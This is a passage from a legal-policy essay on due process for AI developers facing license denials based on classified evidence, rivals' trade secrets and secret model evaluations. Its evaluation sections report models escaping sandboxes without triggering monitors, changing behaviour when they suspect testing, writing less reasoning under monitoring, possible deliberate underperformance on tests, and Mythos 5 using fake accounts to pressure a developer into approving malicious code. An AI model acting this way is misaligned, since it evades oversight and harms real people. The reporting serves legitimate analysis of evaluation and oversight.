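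The British advocates compared closed hearings with a trial in which both sides see all the evidence that the court uses. In the United States, when a company faces classified evidence, the judge usually reads it alone, as in *Jifry*. Compared with that, even a special advocate who cannot talk to the company is an improvement. The main danger is that agencies would offer a special advocate where they might otherwise have let the company's own lawyer see the evidence.

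### What an agency could do by rule

An AI agency could copy most of Subpart I by regulation if Congress had given it the usual power to make procedural rules. It could require its staff to give notice of classified evidence, write an unclassified statement and allow time for clearances. It could tell its hearing officers to discount evidence that the applicant could not rebut. It could also bind itself not to deny a license on an allegation it could not summarize, which would be close to the rule in *AF (No 3)*. Courts generally hold agencies to their own rules, but a later administration could repeal them.

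The NRC won the Diablo Canyon case because no statute or regulation required the hearing that the group wanted. A developer would be in much the same position under a rule that the agency "may" admit cleared counsel, but a court could enforce a rule that it "shall" admit them unless a senior official explains in writing what harm would follow.

An agency could probably also set up a limited form of special advocate for its own hearings. It could assign two of its own cleared employees, a lawyer and an engineer, to argue against the staff's secret evidence, and keep them apart from the officials who wrote the denial. This would avoid delays over clearances, though a developer might doubt that they would argue hard against colleagues.

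Some features need a statute. Only Congress could reliably override another agency's veto over access, or let a court review the refusal of a clearance to a lawyer, since *Egan* leaves room for legislation. Even then, the executive branch might argue that the Constitution gives the President the final say. Congress would also have to authorize special advocates in court under a law like section 1327, which sends classified records to the judges alone. Because of *Greene*, an agency should have explicit authority to rely on evidence the applicant never sees. The NRC has a stronger legal basis for this than most agencies, because the Atomic Energy Act directs it to write rules for hearings that involve secrets.

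American law already contains a version of the special advocate. In 1996 Congress created a court to deport foreign terrorists and provided for a panel of cleared attorneys to represent permanent residents before it. These attorneys may read the classified evidence and challenge its truth before the judge in private, and can go to prison if they reveal it to the person they represent. The court heard no cases in its first quarter century, so there is no record of how well the attorneys perform. An AI statute could borrow the provision, but it should add a cleared technical expert and let the advocate put neutral written questions to the developer after reading the file.

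## Trade secrets and protective orders: Monsanto and the antidumping cases

Cleared lawyers and special advocates exist because governments will not show their own secrets to ordinary lawyers. Another company's trade secrets are easier to handle, because an agency can usually show them to the applicant's outside lawyers and experts under a protective order and punish anyone who passes them on. The Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission (ITC) routinely do this in disputes over cheap imports. A developer that lost a license because of a rival's data could ask for its outside lawyers and experts to see that data under a similar order.

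### Monsanto's pesticide data

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what the government may do with secrets that a company hands over to get a license. A pesticide maker must register its product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and the EPA requires test data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued over a 1978 law that let the EPA use one company's data to approve another company's product and publish much of that data.

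Justice Blackmun first held that the data could be property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and state law largely determines what counts as property. Missouri law protected trade secrets, but an owner loses that protection by telling the secret to people who have no duty to keep it.

Whether the EPA would be taking Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

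- Before October 22, 1972, the statute did not address how the EPA could use or disclose test data. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so there was no taking.
- From then through September 30, 1978, companies could mark their trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from publishing them or using them for another applicant without consent. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
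- From October 1, 1978, the statute gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. The EPA could use other data for a later applicant, which had to offer payment during the first 15 years. Monsanto knew these terms when it applied, so there was no taking.

A licensing agency can therefore demand trade secrets on terms it announces in advance, if those terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Blackmun called the submission voluntary and noted that Monsanto could sell a pesticide only abroad if it valued the secret more than U.S. sales. That was presumably a poor alternative for Monsanto, as it would be for an AI developer that earns most of its money in the United States.

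If the two companies could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration. Monsanto could then sue the government for any loss on the data from 1972 to 1978 that the award did not cover. It could not stop the EPA from using the data, because the Constitution does not require the government to pay before it takes property.

### Using one lab's data against another

The EPA used earlier applicants' data to spare later applicants the cost of repeating the tests. An AI agency might instead use a rival's data to refuse an applicant, for example by showing that the rival's safeguards stop attacks that the applicant's do not. A payment scheme like the one for pesticides would make little sense here, since no developer should have to pay for the evidence used to refuse its application. The rival would also lose very little from the comparison itself because, as Blackmun noted, officials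 do not disclose one company's data by consulting it while they review another's application.

The applicant's right to answer the evidence puts the rival's trade secret at risk. If the agency gave the data to the applicant's engineers without restrictions, it could destroy the secret. A protective order should prevent this by binding everyone who reads the data to secrecy. The rival would then have a weak claim that the government had taken its property.

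If the agency promised in an access agreement under the June 2026 executive order to use a developer's data only to assess that developer's own model, using that data in a competitor's license proceeding would resemble breaking the promise Congress made to pesticide makers in 1972. The government might owe the developer compensation, and details of how to train a frontier model are probably worth far more than Monsanto's test data. Congress could avoid this problem by specifying from the start that the agency may compare applicants and show the evidence to their lawyers under a protective order.

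### Pencils and the right to see a competitor's figures

*Monsanto* concerns the government's obligations to the owner of a secret. In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit addressed the government's obligations to a company when it uses secret information against that company. Dixon Ticonderoga, a pencil company, accused its competitor Royal Brush of shipping Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices. Customs officials visited the Philippine factory and calculated that it could not have made all the pencils that American importers had bought from it in 2018.

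Customs withheld the factory's production figures and its officials' photographs of the site because they were confidential business information. After a lower court ordered it to provide summaries, Customs replaced the figures with the word "number" or "no." and described one photograph as "photo of a different sign", which left Royal Brush little way to check the calculation.

Judge Dyk held that Customs had violated due process. He relied on *Greene v. McElroy*, the engineer's security clearance case, and wrote that he knew of no court that had exempted business secrets from the duty to disclose evidence. Customs had argued that the Trade Secrets Act barred disclosure unless a statute or regulation provided for a protective order, and none did. Dyk called this theory untenable, because an agency could then avoid a constitutional duty by not writing a rule. He held that Customs had inherent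 authority to issue a protective order, even though Congress had dropped a clause on such orders from an earlier version of the bill.

The court also did not require Royal Brush to prove that the missing information would have changed the outcome. If an agency relies on new and material evidence that it withheld, that violation is enough. This standard is more generous to the company than the one in *Hesai*, and much more generous than the one in *Al Haramain*. Seven weeks after the ruling, the government asked a court to send back another customs case and said that a protective order was coming, according to Trade Law Daily's *US Asks for Remand in EAPA Case, Says Protective Order Incoming* (2023).

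*Royal Brush* is probably the best precedent for a developer facing a rival's evidence. If the Commerce Department relied on another company's jailbreak report when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic could have cited the case to argue that its lawyers should see the report. The ruling would also help fill the FRONTIER Act's gap on protective orders.

A court hearing an AI case might not have to follow the decision, however, because the Federal Circuit hears only certain kinds of appeals, including customs disputes. The government had also conceded that Royal Brush had a right to due process, while a first-time license applicant would have to establish that it had one. Dyk also recognized an exception for national security secrets, so the agency could still withhold a competitor's report that it had properly classified.

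Another exception covers decisions that resemble lawmaking. In *Norwegian Nitrogen Products Co. v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court let the Tariff Commission withhold American manufacturers' cost data from a company that wanted to challenge a new duty, because the duty applied generally. An AI agency could similarly use developers' secret data to set a safety threshold for every model, and it might not have to show the data to any of them. An agency that wanted to avoid disclosure might therefore prefer a general rule to a finding about one developer.

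### How an antidumping protective order works

In an antidumping case, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign companies are selling goods too cheaply in the United States, and the ITC decides whether this harms American producers. The evidence consists largely of the companies' costs, prices and customer lists, which their competitors would very much like to have. Congress set out the procedure in 19 U.S.C. 1677f(c), reproduced in the United States Code Annotated's *Access to information* (2024). It works roughly like this:

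1. A company marks its submission as proprietary and attaches a public summary detailed enough for a reader to understand the substance. If it cannot summarize something, it must explain why. The agency may reject an unwarranted claim of secrecy and return the material.
2. Commerce issues a protective order, within two business days if the case began with a petition. A party's representative, usually an outside lawyer, applies for access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to business proprietary information*, a party generally gets no more than two independent representatives, and Commerce normally approves them within five days.
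3. The representatives can read all the proprietary information in the case, with a few exceptions. The agency may withhold classified or privileged material, and specific information for which there is a "clear and compelling need" for secrecy. The identities of customers stay secret for part of the case.
4. Everyone with access may use the information only for that case. They may not show it to their clients, and must return or destroy it afterward.

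If a company refuses to let approved readers see information that Commerce thinks it should release, Commerce returns the information and does not consider it. The company can keep its secret, but cannot use it as evidence without letting the other side see it. This rule would be useful to an AI agency that received a complaint about an applicant from a rival.

Economists and other consultants may also read the data if they work under an approved lawyer's direction, or if they regularly appear before the ITC and represent a party. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024), readers may not discuss the data with anyone else unless the ITC's secretary and the data's owner both consent in writing. They must lock it away and may not put it on a shared computer system that unapproved people can access.

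The ITC can bar a person who breaks the order, as well as their partners, employer and employees, from practicing before it for up to seven years. This gives a law firm a strong reason to supervise its staff. The ITC can also refer the case to federal prosecutors or a professional ethics panel, strike the party's briefs, or issue a reprimand.

The breaches in the ITC's 2024 summary were accidents. In one case, lawyers filed a corrected brief, but readers could still recover the confidential data from it electronically. In another, an economic consultant put confidential pricing data on a slide, showed it at two meetings that included unapproved people, and then displayed it at a public hearing. The consultant received a private letter of reprimand. These cases suggest that professionals mostly try to obey the orders, but deliberate misuse is harder to detect than accidents like these.

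*Legal Underpinnings* (2025), a law review article on ITC practice, notes that companies rely on these protections to keep their data from competitors, and that the lawyers depend on the companies' confidence in the system. An AI agency would have to earn the same confidence, because a developer that expected its submissions to leak would give the agency as little as possible.

### When a company's own lawyer may read the file

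The ban on showing data to the client leaves open whether the client's in-house lawyers count as the client. *US Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, concerned a trade court's decision to give outside lawyers access to confidential data but refuse it to U.S. Steel's own lawyers. The trade court accepted that the in-house lawyers took no part in competitive decisions. But it thought that people who stayed within one company were more likely to disclose something by accident, and that these lawyers might later move into other jobs there.

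Chief Judge Markey held that the trade court could not exclude the lawyers solely because they were in-house. Some outside lawyers are also very close to their clients, and a few sit on their clients' boards, so a court has to consider what each lawyer actually does. It may have to exclude a lawyer involved in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on or taking part in company decisions, such as pricing and product design, made in light of similar information about a competitor.

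The same court later applied this test to approve access for a general counsel of the Tandy Corporation, according to a decision of the GSBCA, a board that heard disputes over government contracts. In *US Sprint Communications Company Limited Partnership* (1991), GAO, the congressional office that reviews contract awards, listed practical factors, including whether the lawyer mainly handles litigation or also advises on prices and production, and how separate the lawyer is from the employees who make competitive decisions.

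At the time, the ITC barred all in-house lawyers from seeing confidential data in its own proceedings, and Markey left that rule in place. The ITC's current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), uses the competitive decisionmaking test and covers past, present and likely future involvement.

Under this test, an AI developer's in-house litigator might qualify. A general counsel who helps decide when to release a model, or how strict its safeguards should be, probably would not. A start-up with one lawyer for everything would have to hire an outside firm.

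### What the public may see

Other rules limit what the agency may release to the public. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, whether through an official release or a leak. But Dyk held in *Royal Brush* that a disclosure required by due process has that authority.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court considerably broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received in food stamp purchases. Many courts had used a 1974 test that treated commercial or financial information as confidential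 only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

Justice Gorsuch found no such requirement in the statute. He held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. He left open whether private information loses its protection without that assurance. The ruling overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*.

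A rival lab's unpublished test results would easily qualify for FOIA's trade secrets exemption if the agency had promised to keep them private. An applicant therefore could not count on getting them through a FOIA request and would have to rely on due process or another statute. The exemption covers only information obtained from others, so an agency might have to justify withholding its own evaluation scores and methods on some other ground, such as classification, except where they revealed a developer's secrets.

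Congress could require more openness than FOIA does. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* opened health and safety data to the public while generally protecting manufacturing processes, and Blackmun thought such disclosure could effectively check the EPA's decisions. An AI statute could require the agency to publish test scores but not training methods, though it would need an exception for results that explain how to carry out an attack.

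### Why AI data is harder to share

An antidumping lawyer can hire an economist who has never worked for a steel company. People who know how frontier models behave in training are much scarcer, and many work for a few competing labs, own shares in them or hope to join one. The ITC's test would exclude many of them, because it covers likely future relationships as well as present ones. Professors and independent evaluators could do some of the work, but they may know less about the newest methods, and some depend on the labs for money or access to models.

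The threat of punishment would also deter engineers less. Losing the right to appear before the ITC can ruin a trade lawyer's practice, but an engineer who reads a rival's safety file once and then returns to building models may never want to appear before the AI agency again. Engineers also cannot forget a useful idea when the case ends. The trade court in *U.S. Steel* worried that nobody could keep so much confidential information separate in their mind, and a training technique may be easier to remember than a volume of steel prices.

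An agency cannot easily solve the problem by removing names. The antidumping statute lets agencies release proprietary information in a form that does not identify any company, but there are so few frontier labs that an average score for "other developers" might let each of them work out what its rivals had scored.

The applicant's engineers may also be the only people who can explain the data. Suppose the agency refuses a license because a rival's model resisted 98 percent of attacks and the applicant's resisted 80 percent. The applicant's engineers might see from the rival's test log that the rival had run the test with an extra filter that its product lacks. A lawyer reading the log might miss this and could not show the log to the engineers. In *Royal Brush*, by contrast, a competent accountant could check whether a factory's machines could have produced a given number of pencils.

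### Supervised inspection and other remedies

The agency could let an approved expert inspect the rival's data in a room the agency controls, on a computer with no internet connection. The expert could repeat calculations and ask the rival's engineers about the test, but could take away only notes that the agency had checked. This would make the data harder to copy, but the expert could still remember it, so the agency could also bar the expert from related work at any competing lab for perhaps a year.

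Some questions would still need the applicant's engineers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of business proprietary information*, Commerce may disclose proprietary data to anyone the owner authorizes in writing. An AI agency could ask the rival to approve one named engineer, or to release only the test settings. The test settings would often be enough to find a mistake, and they are usually less valuable to a competitor than the training methods. This would not work for a test that loses its value once developers know the questions.

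Judge Nichols, dissenting in *U.S. Steel*, suggested that a court could appoint a neutral expert acceptable to both sides. The expert would read the documents and tell the court what they showed without revealing trade secrets. An agency could use the same method if no suitable expert would work for the applicant. The agency should let the applicant send the expert written questions, because the expert may not otherwise know which details matter.

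If the rival refused all of these arrangements, the agency could follow Commerce's practice and disregard the data. If the data suggested that the applicant's model was dangerous, the agency could still use it as a lead, as it might a classified benchmark score, and base any denial on a test of its own that it can disclose.

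## Tests the applicant cannot inspect: the Houston teacher ratings

A protective order lets an approved expert read a rival's data, but it helps much less when the evidence is a score from a test that nobody outside the testing organization can inspect. Houston teachers faced this problem when they risked dismissal over ratings calculated by a company's proprietary software. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal trial court let their due process claim go forward. A developer that failed an undisclosed model evaluation would be in much the same position, although it could check the result in ways the teachers could not.

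### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated teachers partly by how much their students improved on standardized tests, using EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith explained the system in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The software calculated the difference between the average growth of a teacher's students and the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided that difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five categories by this score. A teacher who scored below −2 was "well below" average. Scores of −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different categories, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

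A teacher could lose their job because of a low score. Student performance made up half of the overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and in 2012 the district added low scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on progress toward that goal.

SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score from this information. The teachers' expert could not reproduce one either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could.

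A data-entry mistake or a software bug could make a score wrong, and the district would not promptly correct it. The software compared teachers with one another, so a teacher needed everyone's data to be sure of one score. Correcting one teacher's data also meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay SAS again, and the new analysis could change everyone else's score.

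### Why the due process claim survived

Texas law gave these teachers a fairly generous hearing, with a representative, a hearing examiner and the right to cross-examine witnesses. But cross-examining a district official about a score would achieve little if the official had never seen how the software worked.

Smith relied on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had questioned its director, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that due process required a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was even stronger in one respect, because urine tests are routine, whereas experts still disagreed about whether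 software could measure good teaching. The district replied that the score was only one factor at a hearing, but Smith wrote that, given the district's policies, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score.

The teachers won this point only on whether the software had calculated their scores correctly. They lost their argument that the scores were a bad measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets a government use an imprecise measure that has some rational connection to a legitimate goal. Smith also dismissed their vagueness and equal protection claims.

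The district had argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but he wrote that the district still could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If an agency's policy of basing employment decisions on secret algorithms violates due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The pencil importer in *Royal Brush* had a right to see the secret figures under a protective order, whereas Smith's remedy keeps the algorithm secret and ends the agency's use of the score.

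Smith had only refused to rule for the district before trial, so the teachers had not yet won. The two sides settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district gave up less than that suggests, since it had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

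The opinion came from a trial court, so no other court has to follow it, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Smith also cited a contrasting case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. An AI agency would try to rely on *Loomis* by calling its benchmark score one factor among many. A developer could test that claim by asking whether the agency had ever licensed a model that failed the benchmark.

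### A failed evaluation compared with a low rating

An agency that buys a test from an outside company, or receives only a score from the NSA, relies on a number it cannot verify, as the Houston district did. This is a problem even before the applicant asks to see anything, and the agency could reduce it by having its own engineers audit the test.

The developer is better off than a Houston teacher because it has the model. It can run public tests and compare the results, and its score does not depend on other developers' data unless the agency grades on a curve. Like the urine sample in *Banks*, the model can be tested again as long as the developer or the agency has kept the exact version tested. An agency that lost its test records and could not identify the version it used would be open to an argument based on *Banks*.

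In other respects the teachers had a stronger case than a license applicant would. Most had contracts that gave them a protected interest, which a first-time applicant might not have. Houston could also accept Smith's remedy easily, because principals could still watch lessons and judge the teaching. If a court barred an AI agency from using its only test of a dangerous skill, the agency might have to license a dangerous model. A court applying *Mathews* would probably accept less than full replication to keep the test usable.

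*Houston* helps a developer who believes its score was miscalculated, for example because the evaluators marked a failed attack as a success. It offers very little to a developer who believes the test is a bad measure because its tasks are too easy for the results to predict real attacks. That developer would do better to argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the denial was arbitrary.

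### Why evaluators hide the questions

AI models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet. If test questions and solutions appear there, a later model may repeat an answer it has memorized, and its score will overstate its skill. On a test of dangerous skills, this accident hurts the developer by making its model look more capable of harm than it is. A developer that cheated deliberately would usually try to lower the score. If it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact.

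Some tests contain dangerous information. Evaluators need an answer key to check whether a model can help someone grow a lethal virus, and a good key is partly a set of instructions. A hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. New tasks also take experts a long time to write, so an agency that gave its questions to every applicant would soon run out.

These reasons for secrecy are better than SAS's, because disclosure would damage the test or endanger the public, not only reduce a company's profits. But they apply mainly to the tasks and answers, and much less to settings such as the number of attempts.

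### How a test can give the wrong answer

Grading mistakes are common enough to matter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One customer service test counted an empty response as a success on impossible tasks, so a program that did nothing scored 38 percent on its airline questions. On a hacking test called CVE-Bench, better design reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percent. A developer could lose its license because of an inflated hacking score.

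Tools and prompting can change a score just as much. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reports a score of 95 percent on a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, using better prompts, more tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 percent on the same puzzles. The teams also used different models, so the setup does not explain the whole difference. Still, a score like 72 percent is hard to interpret without a description of the setup.

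A test result also depends on which runs are counted. In a December 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). But that figure excludes the 64 percent of the model's total runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of all runs there. The higher figure is the better guide to what the model can do, while the lower one is closer to what it would probably do when asked. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A developer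 whose denial letter cited only "45 percent" would not know which sandbox or version of the model the figure came from, or whether it included refusals.

Sometimes the test environment is broken. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company built all four tests and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the open internet. An evaluator who did not know about the mistake might record these runs as deliberate attacks on outsiders, which would be at least partly unfair because the model had false information about where it was.

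### Models that suspect a test

Many recent models consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, ifeng reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

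A model can wonder whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To help find out whether such awareness changes behavior, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated behavior tests. An AI judge scored each transcript, the full record of a run, for whether the model's awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it did in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

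A model that suspects it is being tested may hide a dangerous ability, or it may behave worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

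A company defending such a model would say the model thought the people were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse for AISI by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advised evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it weakens a developer's argument that its model was only playing along.

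Even evaluators with full access to a test can disagree about what its results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. An agency that relies on either explanation should tell the applicant which one, because the applicant would need different evidence to rebut each.

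### What METR learned from the withheld material

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared what an AI company publishes with what the company knows. The roles are the reverse of those in a license denial, since the company holds the secrets and the reviewer asks to see them, but the comparison shows how much a summary can leave out.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for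 confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though this did not change their conclusion. An applicant that receives only a summary of a failed test cannot tell whether the missing details would change how much the test should count.

Another METR review found a counting error in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research, and the report counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

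### Ways to check a secret test

An agency can let a developer check for many of these errors without handing over the questions. The easiest step is to disclose the scoring method and the test settings, including the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the safeguards, the treatment of refusals and the rule for passing. The developer could then notice if the agency had tested an early version or left refusals out of the total, but not if a grader had marked an answer wrongly. Smith would not have thought such a description sufficient by itself, since the Houston teachers had one.

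To find grading mistakes, the developer needs the transcripts of its own model's runs. The transcripts show the commands the model typed, the responses it received and when a grader decided it had succeeded. An engineer could spot a broken tool, a password left in a file, an unintended internet connection or an attack wrongly graded as working. This is probably the most valuable of the substitutes, because the developer knows how its model behaves and the agency may not. But the transcripts also contain the tasks. The agency could remove the most sensitive parts, or release only the runs that decided the outcome, and let approved outside experts review the rest under a protective order.

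Transcripts also take a lot of reading. Anthropic found its first three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident only after gathering transcripts to give to METR. An agency should therefore let the developer search its records for patterns, rather than assume that a few selected transcripts are enough. Even a complete set would not reveal a suspicion the model never wrote down.

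A developer that sees five typical tasks as samples, with the grader's notes, can object that the instructions are ambiguous or that a task measures general programming skill instead of hacking. It can also run the samples on its own equipment to check that its model works with the agency's software. But the agency chooses the samples, and the developer would not notice a flaw in one of the hidden tasks. Samples would be more convincing if the agency drew them at random and let an outsider confirm that it had.

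A rerun by a third party comes closest to what the court required in *Banks*. The agency and the developer would agree on an evaluator, which would retest the same version of the model under secrecy. This would catch a wrong version, a faulty installation or an unlucky result, since the same model can pass a test one day and fail it the next. The two sides should agree beforehand on the number of runs, so that neither can keep asking for more until it likes the result. A rerun that copied every setting would also copy any mistake in the grading rules, so the evaluator should be free to read the model's answers and change the setup.

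The evaluator also needs enough independence to report what it finds. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed parts of it, although it removed nothing. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that on October 15 the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff members almost the same internal access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic still blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. But METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. An AI agency could adopt the same rule for a rerun, so that the applicant would at least know how much of the result rested on evidence it could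 not see.

The agency could publish old test sets once it had replaced them. Outside researchers, with much more time and a wider range of expertise than any single applicant, could then look for wrong answer keys or tasks that were unfair to one company's models. Their findings would come too late to help a developer in a pending case unless the agency agreed to reopen decisions over serious errors. Publication also does not work for tasks that remain dangerous. But a developer could run a retired set on its model before applying. If the model passed that set easily and then failed the secret one, the developer would have a specific reason to ask for a rerun.

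None of these checks would settle whether a well-run test measures real danger. Two experts can read the same transcript, agree that the model broke into the practice network, and still disagree about whether it could break into a bank. The developer should be able to respond in writing to the agency's judgment on that question, so it needs to know what the agency inferred from the score as well as how the agency calculated it. If the benchmark is classified, the agency may be able to provide only some of these checks, and the most realistic is probably a rerun by an evaluator with a security clearance.

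## A hypothetical license denial worked through

Suppose Congress has passed a law under which the agency must renew a developer's one-year license if the model stays within a published limit on a test of dangerous skills, its safeguards work, and the developer stores its weights securely. An American company with a model on sale applies on time, but the agency's staff want to refuse the renewal. Their file contains the company's own safety logs, a secret government hacking test, a rival's confidential results, and a classified report that a foreign intelligence service has reached the company's servers.

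The agency must renew a license that meets the conditions, so the company has a protected interest. Its old license stays in force until the agency decides. The invented statute expressly allows classified evidence, so the company can't rely on *Greene*. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

Parts of the example resemble real bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 bill would have the Energy Department begin evaluating AI models within 90 days of enactment, and that some of those evaluations would be classified.

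### Who may see each item

| Evidence | Who may read it in full | On what terms | What others get | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safety logs | Anyone at the company | No order needed; the agency keeps them from rivals | The public gets a redacted version | *Ralls*; *People's Mojahedin* (2010) |
| Secret government test | The company's cleared lawyer and one cleared expert | A secrecy agreement and a government reading room | The company gets the score, settings, scoring rules and redacted transcripts | *Al Haramain*; *Kashem*; *Houston* by analogy |
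| Rival's results | Outside lawyers and independent experts | A protective order | The company gets a summary and the test settings | *Royal Brush*; *U.S. Steel* on in-house lawyers |
| Classified intelligence report | The judges, and cleared counsel if the intelligence agency agrees | A clearance and a need to know | The company gets an unclassified summary | *Jifry* on withholding; *Kashem* on the summary |

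For the safety logs, the company mainly needs to know how the staff read them. Suppose the logs have a 19-day gap, and the staff conclude that the company switched off a safeguard. If the agency mentions the gap, an engineer may be able to show that the records for those days are on another system. The engineer wouldn't know to look for those records if the agency mentioned only "deficiencies in the logs".

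Legal support for access to the secret test is weaker, because *Al Haramain* and *Kashem* don't bind the D.C. Circuit and neither guarantees an expert. The agency should therefore write this access into its own rules, as the NRC has done. It also needs to hold the records itself. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would rely on independent organizations to verify models. If such an organization gave the agency only a score, the agency would have no transcripts to show anyone.

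*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI copyright lawsuits that would be a useful addition to the antidumping rules for handling the rival's results. An approved expert would report conclusions to the court and the parties without disclosing the raw data or model weights. In the hypothetical case, the expert could tell the company's engineers that the rival had counted refusals differently, without describing how the rival's filter works. The rival should be able to object to the wording before the engineers see it.

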